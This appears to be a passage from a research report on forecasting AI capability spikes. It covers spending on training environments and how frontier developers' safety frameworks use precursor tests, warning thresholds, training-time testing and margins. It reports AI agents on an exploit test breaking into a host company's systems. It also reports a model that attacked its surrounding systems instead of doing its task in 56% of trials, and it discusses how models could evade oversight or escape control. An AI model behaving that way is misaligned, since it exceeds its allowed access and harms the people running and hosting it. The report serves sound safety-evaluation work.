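The Mercor figure is an estimate from Sacra's *Mercor*, which puts the company's annualized revenue at $760 million at the end of 2025. Annualized revenue overstates the actual sales of a company growing this fast. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, reports that Mercor's annualized revenue reached $2 billion in June, but its actual revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million. The $614 million figure comes from a financial document described in 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of the revenue came from developers of foundation models, and Mercor paid about two-thirds of it to contractors. Much of the money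 therefore bought experts' time, and the company doesn't say how much of that time went into environments.

Snorkel AI's annualized revenue had been only about $20 million a year earlier, according to *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元* (張, 2026). The article also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that each leading developer spends about $1 billion a year on human training data. The figures for the two smaller companies, Ooak and Halluminate, come from *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) and *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026).

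Investment in suppliers is easier to see than their sales. Mercor raised $750 million in November at a $20 billion valuation, partly to build more environments, according to Foody's *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026). Dina's *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (2026) reports that Bespoke Labs raised $40 million for agent environments in July. But investment reflects what investors hope developers will buy. The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* describes a supplier valued at about 33 times its orders.

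### When the money came and when scores rose

After mathematics and coding, developers paid for copies of websites and office software. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel saw Anthropic increasing its work on biology. Computer security is missing from this sequence because no developer has published a dated record of investing in it.

The table gives separate dates for the earliest recorded investment and for when outsiders could have learned of it. The last column counts from the second date, because outsiders can't treat an investment as a warning until they know about it.

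| Domain | Earliest dated investment | First public sign | Rise in results | Lag from public sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics and coding | Before September 2024 | September 2024, with o1 | September 2024 | None |
| Software engineering | Unknown | September 2025, in a total for all domains | Faster growth since 2024 | None; the sign came later |
| Computer use | Unknown | January 2026 at the latest | No clear jump above trend | Not measurable |
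| Office work | About mid-2024 | September 2025, in a total for all domains | By January 2026 | At most four months |
| Computer security | Unknown | None before the jump | April 2026 | None |
| Research mathematics | Unknown | None specific to research | May to November 2026 | None |
| Financial deal work | 2024 | October 2026 at the latest | None by August 2026 | Still open |
| Laboratory science | By January 2026 | January 2026 at the latest | No dated jump | Still open |

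Office work comes closest to showing a useful lag between spending on training environments and a rise in capability. When Mercor bought the startup Deeptune in July 2026, Deeptune had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications and was already supplying leading developers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That puts the start of its work in about mid-2024. By January 2026, expert graders had rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as good as or better than a human expert's on about 71% of tasks in GDPval, a test that covers 44 occupations.

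The gap between those dates is about 18 months, but there is no evidence that GPT-5.2 trained on Deeptune's applications. It is also impossible to tell from a single score when the improvement happened. An outsider in September 2025 would have known only that Anthropic was considering a large purchase, which could have been for any kind of task.

Spending can also produce a false alarm, as computer use shows. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of website replicas to train ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, 300 replicas would cost $6 million. That buys a lot of practice material, yet METR's 2025 comparison found that models were improving at computer use only about as fast as at software tasks, and later scores don't establish a jump above trend.

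Security is the most worrying case in which spending failed as an advance sign. Barber and Denain expected growth mainly in coding and office work, and Kourabi and Patel's list of specialized domains, which ranged from chip design to medical records, did not include security. Three months later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the company was right that the model's cyber skills came from general improvements, there may have been no spending on security environments to find. Heavy spending on coding was visible, but it gave no more reason to expect stronger cyber skills than to expect better accounting software.

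Spending on training environments was a misleading sign in mathematics. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that mathematics "might be shrinking" as a share of the market, and another said that practice on it didn't transfer well. The Navier–Stokes proof followed eight months later. Mathematics problems don't need a replica of a website and often don't need tools, so a developer can make many of them for little money. OpenAI has not disclosed whether its use of mathematics tasks rose or fell.

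### Visibility, specificity and timing

A leading indicator has to be visible, specific to a domain and available before the result. These requirements are hard to meet together in the market for training environments, because the most specific information is also the most secret.

Suppliers tend to announce revenue when they want investors or customers. They seldom disclose what a particular developer bought, and an exclusive contract gives both sides a reason not to disclose the purchase. Developers are also doing more of the work themselves. Barber and Denain's interviewees said this avoids paying the supplier's margin and keeps training priorities confidential, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human data team. Purchases could therefore fall while training in the same domain increases. Mercor's total revenue will also become a less useful sign, since the company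 expects less than a third of it to come from foundation-model developers by 2030.

Halluminate's sales come closest to a domain-specific signal, because the company sells only finance environments. Its chief executive told Shao that four of the top five American developers of closed models are paying customers. A rise in its sales would be decent evidence that developers want better financial agents.

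Most environments are harder to classify. A developer can combine a copy of Slack, a browser and a code editor into one task, so the model practices communication, research and programming together. Because transfer between domains is so uneven, even an itemized list of purchases would not reliably predict which capabilities will improve. A forecaster who had counted only Moonshot's security tasks would probably have missed most of Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement at exploits.

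Even when the domain is clear, spending is a poor guide to when a jump will happen, because buyers often spend on domains where training has already worked. Coding remains in demand partly for this reason. Kourabi and Patel think companies even buy failed startups for private code that they can turn into environments. Spending also has to continue after a model improves. Halluminate's chief executive estimates that its environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for training, although he has an interest in saying so. High spending in a domain can therefore mean that a jump is coming, has already happened or is getting harder to repeat.

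Capabilities can also jump without new purchases of environments. Developers reuse website replicas for later models and feed records of old attempts into mid-training. They can also run more attempts on tasks they already own. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI made 18 months of progress by post-training the same base model, GPT-4o. Much of that progress came from more computing, which an environment budget would not show.

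### Tests that can become training tasks

The same environment can serve as a test or as training material, depending on whether the developer uses the score to update the weights.

Training environments are the main business of most suppliers. An employee of one startup told Barber and Denain that requests for them outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Halluminate makes both. In August 2026 it tested seven leading models on 88 tasks from simulated company acquisitions, and the best model averaged 51%. It builds new training environments based on the kinds of failure it finds.

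This makes spending on dangerous domains especially hard to interpret. A safety team that pays for 500 simulated network attacks may want to measure the risk before a release. The training team could later increase that risk by training the model on the same attacks, at almost no further cost. Outsiders could not tell from the purchase order whether this had happened, because only the developer has records of which tasks were used in training.

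Finance may be a fairer test of the indicator because outsiders can see the specialized spending before any clear jump in results. If spending predicts progress, models should improve faster at deal work than at office tasks that attract less money. Researchers should check this with an independent test, since higher scores on Halluminate's own benchmark might only reflect practice on very similar tasks.

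### What buying skills one at a time implies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew a different lesson from this market in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argues that if models could learn as people do, they would not need a supply chain of companies to teach them to use web browsers and Excel, since people don't have to rehearse every program they might one day use. In his view, either models will soon learn on the job, which would make this preparation pointless, or they won't, and human-like AI is not close.

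He considers the reply that developers only need this training to build an automated AI researcher, which could then solve the problem of learning, but finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could do so. He also notes that an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint, so the purchases suggest that developers expect models to generalize poorly.

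Another reply is that training a skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Dwarkesh Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he says most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. His example is a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. A developer could train a model for that task, but it would not be worth building a separate training process for each laboratory's way of preparing slides.

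A commenter below the essay accepts that current models need far more practice than people but doubts that this will remain a barrier. Just as pretraining on enough varied text gave models a general understanding of the world, training in enough varied environments might produce agents that can enter an unfamiliar situation, take notes and work out what to do. The commenter adds that a large group of AI agents could find its own weaknesses and build environments to fix them. The group might then learn new jobs faster than people do, even if it needed 1,000 times as much data.

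The purchases are weak evidence for Dwarkesh Patel's conclusion. When a task costs less than the computing used to train on it, a developer may buy it for a small gain in reliability, even if the model could have learned much of the skill elsewhere. The experiments on small models support him more strongly, because performance on logic puzzles improved mainly with practice on the same kind of puzzle. The cyber results only partly support the commenter, because exploit development is close to the programming that models had practiced heavily.

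How well records of training environments can forecast spikes depends on how broadly models generalize. If models generalize poorly, a detailed record should show fairly well where spikes can occur, and the main obstacle to forecasting is secrecy. If broad training starts to produce general agents, even a complete record would miss spikes in domains where nobody had bought tasks.

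## What spikes do to tests meant to give early warning

Neither spending nor a list of training tasks reliably shows where the next capability spike will come, so developers depend on testing the models themselves. The leading AI companies use easier tests or tests of component skills to rule out a dangerous ability or to decide when to look more closely. During a spike, these tests can fail to give early warning because the precursor skill doesn't improve before the model passes the threshold, or because it improves as expected but too late for anyone to act.

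Late warnings are the better documented problem. In computer security, a warning that would normally come nine months ahead could come only about ten weeks ahead if a model jumped as far above the trend as Claude Mythos Preview did. Wider margins and tests during training can recover some of that time. If performance on a precursor task stays flat, evaluators have to test the dangerous task itself.

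### How the frameworks use easier tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each dangerous field, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Before releasing a model that might plausibly reach a threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests that "measure proxies" for the dangerous ability. It chooses a warning score for each test in advance. If the model stays below those scores, a group of company leaders may "recommend no further action". The group can also order slower and more expensive studies, such as laboratory work or testing by outside experts.

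Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) deals more explicitly with timing. The company sets "alert thresholds" below each critical capability level (CCL), to "flag when a CCL may be reached" before the next full assessment. An alert leads to a closer look and a response plan. The company calls the gap between the alert threshold and the CCL a "safety buffer", and may test more often or move the threshold if progress speeds up. In April 2026 it added lower capability levels that call for lighter precautions. These cover weapons of mass destruction and a model's ability to evade oversight, but not cyberattacks.

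Both companies can skip the full tests for an updated version of a model they have already assessed, unless they see signs of a significant improvement. Google DeepMind looks for such signs partly in general benchmarks, and may add light versions of its tests for dangerous fields. A spike in one field could go unnoticed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, improved far more at exploits than at long coding projects.

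Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, relies least on fixed tests. The company writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it explains its reasoning in risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. For automated research, it suggests that adding "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" might be sensible. None of the policy's four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks.

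Anthropic used precursors more directly in 2024, when it turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would run more tests on it and speed up work on safeguards.

### Precursors that stay flat and precursors that move too late

A precursor score can stay flat because the model does not need the skill, as with memorized biology when the model has a browser, or because the model was already good at it, as with reproducing known flaws in CyberGym. Testing more often would not help in either case, because the score would be about the same before and after the model passed the threshold.

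Saturated tests also make it harder to rule out a danger. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated AI research, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked (Anthropic, 2026).

The model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra shows how a warning can come late even when skills arrive in the expected order. In February 2026, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of testing, it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that it was.

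About six months passed between the first High model and the alarm over a Critical one. The alarm came early enough for OpenAI to delay Astra's release. But it was late by the standard of OpenAI's framework, which requires extra safeguards while a Critical model is still in development. The company had to pause internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules.

People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

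### How much time a warning leaves

Suppose evaluators consider a certain time horizon in computer security dangerous, and place the warning two doublings below it, at a quarter of its length. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, they have 9.4 months to act. A model seven months ahead of the trend, as Epoch AI estimated for Mythos Preview, leaves them 2.4 months. In general,

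lead time = nD − a

where n is the number of doublings between the warning and the threshold, D is the doubling time, and a is how many months ahead of the trend the new model is. If the result is zero or less, a single model passes the warning and the threshold together. The table shows the lead time in months for Epoch AI's central estimate and for both ends of its 90% interval.

| Position of the warning | On trend | 3 months ahead | 7 months ahead | 13 months ahead |
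|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling below | 4.7 | 1.7 | none | none |
| 2 doublings below | 9.4 | 6.4 | 2.4 | none |
| 3 doublings below | 14.1 | 11.1 | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 doublings below | 18.8 | 15.8 | 11.8 | 5.8 |

These figures are rough. The doubling time comes from time horizons, while the size of the jump comes from an index of benchmark scores, so the two may not be exactly comparable. The calculation also assumes that the model that triggered the warning was on trend.

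Evaluators who test every three months will see the warning a month and a half late on average, which cuts their lead time further, from 2.4 months to 0.9. In the worst case, the model passes the threshold before they see the warning.

Whether ten weeks is enough depends on how much is ready beforehand. OpenAI took 25 days from its August announcement to conclude that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, but it had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February. A company starting from nothing would probably need longer, as would the maintainers of software that such a model could attack.

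### General ability as a warning sign

Evaluators could also watch a model's general level of ability. Morris and colleagues, who proposed the jaggedness index, call this the model's floor and argue that dangerous spikes become more likely as it rises, because specialized skills develop more easily in a model that is already capable. They add that complex catastrophic acts "rarely rely on a single narrow skill". A biological attack, for example, takes reasoning and practical planning as well as knowledge of biology. A model with a high floor is more likely to have all the skills such an act requires.

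The cyber results fit the first part of this argument, because Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both seem to have become much better at attacking software mainly through general training. But the floor has been rising for years, so evaluators can't use it to predict which model or field will produce the next spike. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who tracked only the floor could still be surprised.

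The second part of the argument is weaker when a model has help. Suppose a harmful task has two specialized steps and three general ones, and success at each step is independent of the others. A model that always succeeds at the specialized steps but succeeds at each general step 30% of the time will complete the task in about 3% of attempts. If a person takes over the general steps and succeeds at each 90% of the time, the rate rises to about 73%. Tools such as a browser can also help with steps the model does poorly.

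Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, which needs the model only to replace a rare specialist it would otherwise have to recruit. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns novices, who would depend on the model for much more. A low floor therefore gives some reassurance about novices and about models acting alone, but very little about skilled teams.

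Morris and colleagues accept part of this opposing case. They note that a model with exceptional engineering skills could speed up AI research even if people still had to supply the ideas. They also suggest that an uneven model may be less likely to escape human control, because it needs people to make up for its weaknesses. That doesn't help against misuse, since the people misusing the model would be willing to provide that help.

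### Testing the dangerous task itself

Evaluators can avoid the problem of flat precursors by testing the dangerous task directly, as OpenAI did with Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the test could not measure further ability, and OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in the same browser engine. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

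Testing directly for a dangerous ability gives much better evidence of it than any precursor score. But a test that counts only complete success will not detect the ability until the model has it, so it does little to make warnings come earlier. Awarding partial credit and running each task many times would give evaluators a better chance of seeing the ability develop.

Direct tests need expert time and a steady supply of new tasks. Small tests are also imprecise. A test on 20 flaws with a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. In biology, nobody can safely let a model help make a dangerous pathogen to see whether it succeeds, so evaluators will still need substitutes for direct tests.

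The tests themselves can be dangerous. Earlier in 2026, AI agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later simulated a similar situation and ran GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. The model tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

### Testing after targeted training

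A model's current scores don't show how much a little more training would add. Evaluators can find out by training a copy of the model on the dangerous domain and testing it again. This could help with both failures, because it doesn't rely on a precursor and gives an early look at what a later model might do.

The OLMo-2 experiments support this approach, since the same training had very different effects on two versions of the model that started with equal arithmetic scores.

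OpenAI recommends fine-tuning during evaluation if it plans to release a model's weights, since outsiders could then train the model themselves. That condition seems too narrow for spotting spikes, because the developer or anyone who steals the weights can also train the model further.

The cost depends on how thorough the training is. Thousands of security tasks could cost millions of dollars, not counting computing and staff. A cheaper version, like OpenAI's training of gpt-oss on a few hundred challenges, could be falsely reassuring. If the training works, the developer also has a dangerous model to protect.

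### Testing during training

Testing saved versions of a model while it trains mainly helps with warnings that would otherwise come late. Results from the unfinished version of Mythos Preview suggest that a developer can catch a skill at an intermediate level this way. If performance on the precursor stays flat, testing it more often won't help, but developers can test the target task on the same schedule.

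Tests have to be frequent enough to catch a skill between the warning level and the threshold. If a skill rises from one to the other during two weeks of training, a developer who tests every four weeks has a 50% chance of running no test in that period, while weekly tests would always catch the rise. Such speed is plausible, since OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came eight days after the company began training the underlying model.

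Google DeepMind checks for changes in capability at the end of each post-training run, which may be too late to see a spike develop. OpenAI commits to testing an earlier version only if this is "justified by our forecasts and threat models". A spike departs from the forecast, so under this rule OpenAI could skip early tests in the cases where they matter most.

Frequent testing uses computing power and staff time, and training may have to wait for the results. Automated tests are cheap enough to run every week, but expert studies usually are not. Outside evaluators can take part only if the developer gives them access to unfinished models.

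### Disclosing what developers trained on

If developers disclosed which domains they had trained on, evaluators could choose better precursors and test those domains earlier. This could help with both failures, but only indirectly, because disclosure doesn't measure ability.

The evidence for disclosure is mixed. A record of Moonshot's security material would have helped evaluators choose the right field to test in Kimi K3.1 Pro, but most of the model's improvement probably did not depend on that material. Disclosure is therefore more useful as a reason to test a field than as a reason to skip one. Developers should also say which safety tests they have reused as training tasks, because scores on those tests may no longer reflect wider ability.

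The main drawbacks of publishing lists of training domains are that they could reveal trade secrets and show others how to build a dangerous skill. Anthropic reserves the right to remove details of its training methods from public risk reports, but when it uses outside reviewers, it gives them nearly complete versions. The reviewers may criticize these reports publicly as long as they don't reveal trade secrets. Reviewers could check lists of training domains under the same arrangement.

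### Wider margins

Setting the warning level further below the threshold lengthens the lead time. In the computer security example, each extra doubling between the two adds 4.7 months. This helps only with late warnings, since a precursor that never rises will not reach even a low warning level.

It is hard to know how wide the margin should be. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" between the models it had tested and the dangerous level. An example in its current policy assumes that effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in method, grows ninefold a year. If the buffer refers to effective compute, it would last just under ten months at that rate. If AI doubled the pace of progress, it would last less than five months.

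Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because it could not confidently predict how large a buffer it needed. It considered the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. The jump in cyber skills in 2026 makes that reasoning less reassuring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its misalignment assessment.

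The drawback of a wide margin is that precautions begin long before they are needed. If the warning is set three doublings below the threshold, a developer whose models stay on trend would spend 14 months under precautions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of the burden. After the Hugging Face incident and the first signs that Astra might be Critical, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored.

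Developers can also act on forecasts instead of waiting for a test result. Anthropic's threshold for automated research allows this because it applies if the company comes to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold.

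Developers can also gain time by slowing down. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. A pause in releases gives the company more time to prepare for misuse by the public, but it doesn't by itself stop the company from training stronger models for its own use.
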